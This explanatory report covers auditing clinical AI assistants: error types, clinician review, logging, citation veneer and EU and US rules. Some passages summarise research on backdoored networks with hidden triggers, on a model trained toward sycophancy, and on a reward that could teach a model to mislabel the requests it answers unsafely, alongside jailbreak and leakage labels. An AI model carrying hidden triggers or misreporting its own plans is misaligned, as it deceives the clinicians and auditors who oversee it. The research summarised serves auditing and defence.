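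An **omission** is a fact in the source that the output leaves out. In the experiments by Asgari and colleagues, omissions made up 90 percent of all errors and 77 percent of major ones. The share depends on the standard for counting errors. *One note in three* counted only errors that the panel could not reasonably dismiss, and 23.1 percent of those were omissions.

| Cause | Constraints that reach it | What still gets through |
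|---|---|---|
| Wrong source | Sorting values by date, removing old guidelines, recording the source line and its date | A current document that is itself wrong |
| Wrong reading | A list of local abbreviations, an exact quotation beside each statement, number tracing | Misread words around correct numbers |
| Wrong inference | Coded rules for foreseeable decisions, reasoning before the answer | Conclusions that no rule covers |
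| Omission | Required fields that allow "not documented", checking for one fact at a time | Facts in documents that the software never opened |

The table leaves out fine-tuning and prompting because they can reduce all four kinds of error. Errors can't always be sorted by cause, though. In the African test, the evaluators' comments on 20 of the 50 hallucinations were too vague to identify a cause.

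An omission from the summary and an omission from the software's input need different remedies. A checking model that receives only the notes used for the summary can't detect a missing allergy that was recorded only in another note. To prevent this error, the hospital has to change how the software selects notes, or retrieve allergies and current medicines separately from their fields in the record system.

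### What reviewing clinicians catch

The clinician who signs the document is usually the last safeguard. In the experiment with planted errors in patient messages, physicians sent more than a third of the faulty drafts unedited.

Human review reduced clinically significant errors in notes produced by speech recognition from 63.6 to 7.8 percent, according to *For the record*, a review of voice technology in healthcare. But speech recognition often produces words that make no sense in context, which readers notice easily, whereas a language model's mistakes usually fit the sentence around them. *For the record* also notes that omissions may be especially hard for readers to find, as they are for models that check the output.

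Clinicians do correct some of the most important details. *What do clinicians edit in ambient AI-drafted clinical documentation?* found that they often changed names, medication doses and details of tests. But a study of edits can't show how many wrong doses they left in place.

*Evaluating hospital course summarization* (2025) reports a pilot at NYU Langone Health that compared AI drafts with physicians' own summaries of 100 hospital admissions. Residents edited a smaller share of the AI drafts, but senior physicians then found more inaccuracies in them, according to *How NYU Langone is combating ‘automation bias’* in Becker's Hospital Review. A hospital that takes light editing as a sign of quality could wrongly conclude that the AI drafts were better.

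Unaided clinicians may also report far fewer errors than software does. Fox and colleagues cite a vendor's study of 385 consultations in which an automated reviewer found errors in 24.4 percent of AI notes and clinicians found them in 6.2 percent. The clinicians probably missed some errors, and the software probably counted trivial or false ones, but we can't tell from the two percentages alone how much each contributed to the gap.

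Confirming a suspected error is much easier than finding one. In *One note in three*, two clinicians upheld 32 of 33 errors that the panel had confirmed. They also judged all 13 rejected candidates they saw to be real errors. Fox and colleagues attribute this disagreement to the panel's strict standard. The panel had rated all 13 candidates as important, but it was instructed to reject a candidate whenever there was a defensible reason, such as a documentation convention. Another possibility is that people tend to agree with a specific accusation.

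Human review reduces the errors left by the other constraints but doesn't eliminate them. The setup in Experiment 8, one of the best that Asgari and colleagues tried, left ten major omissions in 25 notes. If a physician found half of them, five would remain, or one for every five notes. A physician reviewing between appointments, who may check the draft only against memory, could well find fewer than half.

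## What an auditor can verify

Suppose the assistant advised continuing metformin based on last year's eGFR of 48, the physician agreed, and the patient later came to hospital with lactic acidosis. An investigator would ask which rule was in force when the assistant gave that advice, whether the assistant applied the rule, and whether the hospital can reproduce the advice. Once the hospital has corrected the fault, the investigator would ask whether the correction broke anything else.

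| Where the rule is | Rule in force | Applied to this case | Reproducible | After a change |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Weights | Only training examples and test results | No record | Only with the same weights, prompt and settings | Any output may differ |
| Prompt | Readable, if the hospital keeps dated versions | The log proves that the model received it | As for weights | Any output of this assistant may differ |
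| Schema | Readable file | Yes for format, no for content | Format yes, content as for weights | Content and connected software need retesting |
| Quoted text | Stored document version | The log shows which passage the model chose | Wording yes, choice of passage as for weights | Mostly limited to answers that use the passage |
| Coded release check | Readable code | Yes, if the log has its input and result | Yes | Software can rerun all test cases |
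| Checking model | Readable prompt | The log shows its verdict | Not always | Needs a full retest |

### Which rule was in force

For everything except the weights, the investigator can open the version in use that day and look for the threshold of 30. The hospital has to record which version ran, because someone may have approved a new prompt a week before the software began using it.

A rule trained into a model's weights has no text for an auditor to read. The developer may still have the training examples, and Ding and colleagues use "auditability" partly to mean keeping such records, with each example linked to clinicians' scores and edits. An auditor can use these records to establish what the developer tried to teach, but not what the model learned.

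An auditor can question the model, but each question shows only how the model answers one input. If a model answers 300 randomly chosen metformin questions correctly, its true error rate on such questions is probably below 1 percent, because a model with a 1 percent error rate would get all 300 right only about 5 percent of the time (0.99^300). This is weak evidence about other kinds of questions. If every test record lists laboratory results from oldest to newest, a model that has learned "use the last eGFR on the page" will score as well as one that has learned "use the most recent eGFR", but it will fail on the first record that lists them from newest to oldest.

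### Reading a rule from the weights

In principle, a network's weights contain the whole rule it follows, so an auditor who could read them would not have to rely on samples of its outputs. *Weight-space programming for auditing clinical decision networks* (Nusrat and Nusrat, 2026) tested whether a language model can read the weights of very small networks that were not themselves language models. Each network took eight numbers describing a radiotherapy request for head-and-neck cancer and decided whether the request could go to automated planning or needed a physicist. A four-rule protocol defined the right decision.

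The researchers used the training data to plant flaws in the networks. Twelve networks ignored one of the rules, three had a hidden trigger that switched off a rule for a narrow range of tumour volumes, and three applied an outdated threshold for the spinal cord dose. The last three are the most similar to a model that still applies an old metformin limit. Claude Opus 5.5 received the protocol and the printed weights of each network, but no tools or test data.

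It identified the broken rule in 16 of the 18 flawed networks, including all 15 without a trigger. For the outdated threshold, it also correctly gave the size of the error, about 3 gray (the unit of radiation dose). It then repaired all 16 networks by changing a median of 3 of the 433 weights. Fourteen of the repairs broke no correct decision in about 420,000 test requests.

Opus did worse on the five networks that had nothing wrong with them. It cleared two without being forced to answer, cleared a third only tentatively after running out of time, raised a false alarm on the fourth and never reached a verdict on the fifth. Nusrat and Nusrat consider this the most important result for clinical approval, since an auditor who can't confirm that a network is sound can't release it for use.

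Opus also wasn't needed to find these flaws. Simple statistics, chosen for each type of flaw, found the same 15. Running the networks against a coded version of the protocol separated all 18 flawed networks from the healthy ones in under a second. Reading the weights was mainly useful for making small repairs and locating each flaw.

The method is very far from working on a clinical assistant. The largest network had 4,801 weights, and a small language model such as Llama 3 8B has about 1.7 million times as many. Printing that model's weights would take 80 billion characters at the roughly ten per weight that the researchers needed. Nusrat and Nusrat also cite an experiment in which GPT-6 Astra could not identify from the weights which of two copies of a 270-million-weight language model had been trained to agree with its user. Hidden triggers are a separate obstacle from size, because developers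 can build ones that no efficient inspection of the weights will reveal.

### Whether the assistant applied the rule

A log of the full prompt proves that the model received the instruction to use the latest eGFR, but the investigator has to judge from the answer whether the model followed it. A coded check leaves better evidence, as long as the software logs both the value it read and the result. A safety flag that the model can only set to "true" provides no evidence.

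A developer can also train the model to record its decision before it answers. *AUDITPLAN* (Jampani, Mishra and Ekbal, 2026) does this with small Qwen models. The model first writes a plan containing a threat label, an action ("answer", "refuse" or "deflect") and a short list of constraints. The threat label is "benign", "jailbreak" (an attempt to get around the model's safety training) or "leakage" (an attempt to extract hidden instructions). Software logs the plan and shows the user only the answer.

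After supervised fine-tuning, the researchers used reinforcement learning with a reward that depends on both parts:

| | Safe answer | Unsafe answer |
|---|---|---|
| Correct plan | +2 | −2 |
| Wrong plan | −0.5 | 0 |

A plan that software can't read earns 0, and smaller terms for qualities such as helpfulness are added to the reward. The aim is to stop the model from earning a high reward by refusing everything. The main comparison used a model with 3 billion weights and tested this reward against one that added separate scores for the plan and the answer. Successful attacks fell from 24.0 percent with the added scores to 11.6 percent with the new reward, and refusals of harmless requests fell from 11.0 to 2.0 percent.

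The plan is less convincing as an audit record. The threat label was correct 72.2 percent of the time, and the answer matched the planned action 80.1 percent. Unreadable plans may explain many of the mismatches, since only 82.8 percent of plans had a valid format. Under the reward table, an unsafe answer loses 2 points after a correct plan but none after a wrong one, so training could teach the model to mislabel the requests it goes on to answer unsafely. The smaller reward terms may offset this incentive.

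A match between the plan and the answer doesn't show that the plan caused the answer. The model writes the plan first, so the plan is part of the input for the answer and can influence it. But the user's request is also part of that input and could lead to the same answer without the plan. A more direct test would be to change "refuse" to "answer" in a logged plan, let the model continue from there, and see whether the answer changes. Jampani and colleagues don't claim that the plan faithfully reflects the model's internal process.

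An auditor can be certain that the record determined the action only where ordinary software acts on the record. Jampani and colleagues suggest a program that replaces the answer with a fixed refusal whenever the plan is to refuse but the answer partly complies. Similarly, if software calculates the action from the eGFR in the metformin form, the auditor knows that this value determined the action. If the model writes both, it may have chosen the action for another reason.

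AUDITPLAN's tests used general chatbot requests. An ordinary question about metformin would get the label "benign", which doesn't record whether the model applied the clinical rule. A clinical version would need its own fields, such as the eGFR, its date and the threshold, and someone would have to test it again.

### Citation veneer

A citation also looks like evidence that the assistant applied the right rule. Harada (2026), in *Detecting Citation Veneer in Guideline-Grounded Clinical and Public Health Large Language Model*, uses the term "citation veneer" for answers that keep convincing signs of a source while the content is wrong, incomplete or unsupported. Harada proposes an audit grid in which each answer gets a tag of six letters, with a capital for yes and a small letter for no:

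- **C**: the answer is correct and complete.
- **E**: the cited source supports the answer as written.
- **N**: all the necessary numbers are there and match the evidence.
- **H**: the answer contains hedging words such as "may".
- **O**: it has ornamental or promotional styling.
- **V**: veneer, which follows automatically when E is yes and C is no.

Suppose the assistant writes "eGFR 48, continue metformin" and quotes the current label, which allows the drug at that value. The tag would be cEnhoV. The label supports the statement, but the advice is wrong for this patient and omits the necessary number, 27. A dashboard that reported only the share of answers with a supporting source would count this answer as a success.

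Harada tried the grid on 120 questions about invented guidelines, with answers in four styles. In the "rushed" style, the source supported 93.3 percent of answers, but only 73.3 percent were correct. The veneer tag applied to 25.8 percent of the rushed answers and 3.3 percent of those that imitated careful checking. These figures don't show how common veneer is, because Harada scripted the answers instead of taking them from a language model, and assigned all the labels alone.

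Reviewers may also find the definition hard to apply. The correct answers in this test came directly from the source sentences, so it isn't obvious how the source could support a wrong answer, unless the answer left out a necessary condition. The metformin case is clearer because the error is in the patient's data. The V tag also doesn't cover a wrong answer whose citation doesn't support it, which gets a small e instead. The grid doesn't measure severity, so a slightly wrong screening interval and a lethal dose can get the same tag.

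### Reproducing the answer

To rerun the request exactly, the investigator needs the same weights, the full prompt, the decoding settings and, if the software picks tokens at random, the random seed. Even then, rounding differences between computers can occasionally change a token.

Auditing is harder when a vendor hosts the model. Nusrat and Nusrat acknowledge that they accessed Claude Opus 5.5 under a general name instead of a dated version, so their results describe the model that the vendor supplied that day. They also couldn't set the sampling options or see the text of the model's reasoning. A hospital with the same access could not be sure that it was querying the same model six months later, so it should store each answer instead of relying on being able to regenerate it.

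If an exact rerun is possible, the investigator can use it to look for the cause of an error as well as to confirm the answer. For example, the investigator can remove last year's note from the prompt and run the request again. If the advice changes from "continue" to "stop", the note very probably contributed to the error.

A minimal log for the metformin case would have seven entries. The examples are invented.

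| Entry | Example | What the investigator can establish |
|---|---|---|
| Model version | Dated version and decoding settings | Which model wrote the answer |
| Prompt version | Version 14, with the full text sent | Whether the instruction to use the latest eGFR was there |
| Retrieved passages | Current US label, last year's clinic note | Which rule and which records the model received |
| eGFR value, date and source | 48, last year, clinic note | That the assistant used an old value |
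| Check results | Contraindication check completed and passed, input 48 from the form | That the check ran on the wrong number |
| Final text | "eGFR 48, stable. Continue metformin." | What the physician read |
| Clinician's edit | None, signed the same day | That the physician accepted the advice unchanged |

In this case, the log shows that the check wrongly took its value from the model's form instead of the laboratory system. But the log doesn't contain the result of 27, so the investigator has to look up in the laboratory system when it arrived and whether the assistant could have read it. The last entry also doesn't show whether the physician checked anything before signing.

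### Whether a correction broke something else

The hospital now wants to correct the fault and show that everything else still works. If the metformin rule is written in code, the hospital can use 302 cases to test every whole-number eGFR from 0 to 150 for both new and existing patients. Changing an approved message affects only the answers that contain it, as long as the model doesn't choose among messages based on their wording.

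Retraining is at the other extreme. Ordinary fine-tuning repaired Nusrat and Nusrat's flawed networks every time, but it changed nearly all the weights. With the better of two settings, it broke a median of 3 previously correct decisions out of 416,809, and at most 114. That is a good result, but the researchers could count the broken decisions only because they had a coded protocol to compare with, and no such protocol exists for everything a clinical assistant writes.

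Small edits to the weights need testing too. One mistaken repair by Opus changed a single weight, and the network then failed to send a physicist 1,181 requests that it had previously sent correctly. Several good repairs also used such large weights that they failed when the researchers ran the networks in 16-bit arithmetic, a common way to save computing time. In most of these cases, every request went to automated planning. A hospital should therefore repeat its tests after changing how a model runs, even if the training stays the same.

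After changing the prompt or the document collection, the hospital can rerun a fixed set of questions and compare the answers. Harada's tags help separate changes in substance from changes in style. Every tag differed between the careful style and a poster-like one, but only 21.7 percent of tags differed in correctness, support, numbers or veneer. Logged plans can show whether a new version resists more attacks only because it labels more harmless requests as attacks, which a count of successful attacks would not show.

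### Record-keeping under the EU AI Act

Article 12 of the AI Act, the European Union's general law on artificial intelligence, requires high-risk systems to be technically able to record events automatically over their whole lifetime. The records must help to identify risks and substantial modifications, and to monitor the system in use. The article specifies log entries only for remote biometric identification, such as face recognition, so it doesn't give hospitals a list of clinical fields to record.

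The European Union postponed these duties in July 2026. Under *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), they apply from 2 December 2027 to the uses listed in Annex III of the Act, and from 2 August 2028 to AI in products under the safety laws listed in Annex I. Those laws include the regulation on medical devices, so the later date applies to an assistant that counts as a medical device and needs an outside body to assess it. Annex III includes emergency patient triage, so the earlier date could apply to a filter that sorts patients' messages by urgency. A tool that only drafts letters may not be high-risk.

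These rules apply to a system already on the market before its compliance date only if its design changes significantly after that date. It will matter a great deal to hospitals whether replacing the language model in an existing assistant counts as a significant change. Systems intended for public authorities must comply by 2 August 2030 even if their design does not change.

*Article 26* on the European Commission's site requires "deployers", here hospitals, to keep the logs they control for a period that suits the system's purpose, and for at least six months. Mishcon de Reya's *Article 19 Automatically Generated Logs* gives the same minimum for providers, the companies that supply the systems. A patient may report a medical injury a year later, so a hospital has good reason to keep its logs as long as the rest of the patient's record, if data protection law allows it.

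Technical standards would clarify what a sufficient log contains, but most don't exist yet. The European Parliament's *AI Act* (2025), a timeline that the Parliament keeps up to date, shows that only one harmonised standard, on quality management, had appeared by October 2026.

### Decision support and planned changes in the United States

US law starts from whether the software is a medical device. A statute of 2016 exempts some decision support software, and the FDA explains its reading of the exemption in *Clinical Decision Support Software* (2026), which replaced a version from 2022. The software has to meet four criteria:

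1. It doesn't process medical images or signals.
2. It displays or analyses medical information.
3. It supports recommendations to a health professional.
4. It lets the professional independently review the basis of each recommendation, so that they don't rely primarily on the software.

The 2026 version makes the exemption more useful for an assistant that gives a single answer such as "stop metformin". Previously, exempt software could only offer a list of options. According to the law firm Hooper, Lundy & Bookman, the FDA now says it won't enforce the device rules against software that gives a single recommendation, if only one is clinically appropriate and the software meets the other criteria.

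The fourth criterion excludes urgent uses. Covington's *5 Key Takeaways from FDA's Revised Clinical Decision Support (CDS) Software Guidance* (2026) says the FDA believes a professional may be unable to review the basis of a time-critical recommendation, but the guidance doesn't define "time-critical". An assistant that advises patients doesn't qualify for the exemption either, because the third criterion covers only professionals. *A Busy Day in the (CDRH) Neighborhood* (Gonzalez and Newberger, 2026) notes that the guidance never specifically mentions artificial intelligence. Hospitals therefore have to work out for themselves how a professional can review the basis of a language model's answer.

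The FDA's recommendations give auditors some help. According to the National Law Review, the software or its labelling should describe the intended use, the required inputs, and how the developer built and validated the algorithm. The software should also show relevant facts about the patient and indicate which of them are missing. A form that displays "eGFR 48, last year" or "unknown" partly does this.

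None of the FDA's four exemption criteria requires a log, so an assistant could qualify for exemption without keeping any record for an investigator to examine.

If the software is a medical device, the manufacturer can ask the FDA to authorise future changes in advance through a predetermined change control plan. The FDA's guidance on these plans calls for a description of each planned change, a protocol for developing and testing it, and an assessment of its benefits and risks. Once the plan is authorised, the manufacturer can make those changes without a new submission for each one. A new threshold in a coded rule is easy to describe in such a plan. Retraining the model is harder to describe, because the manufacturer has to specify in advance how it will detect unwanted effects on every other task.

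### Which duties the methods help with

Coded checks help most with record-keeping, because software can log each run with its input, result and version. Exact quotations and dated source lines help a physician review the basis of a recommendation, as the FDA's fourth criterion requires. Versioned prompts and schemas make changes easier to document. Fine-tuning helps least, although a model trained to write a plan adds an entry to the log.

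No method can carry out the duties that the AI Act gives to people. Article 26 requires a hospital to assign oversight to staff with the necessary competence, training, authority and support, to report serious incidents immediately, and to suspend a system that may present a risk. Software can raise an alarm, but someone has to decide that the metformin patient's lactic acidosis is a reportable incident and switch the assistant off.

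The physician's independent review can't be automated either, and citation veneer can undermine it.
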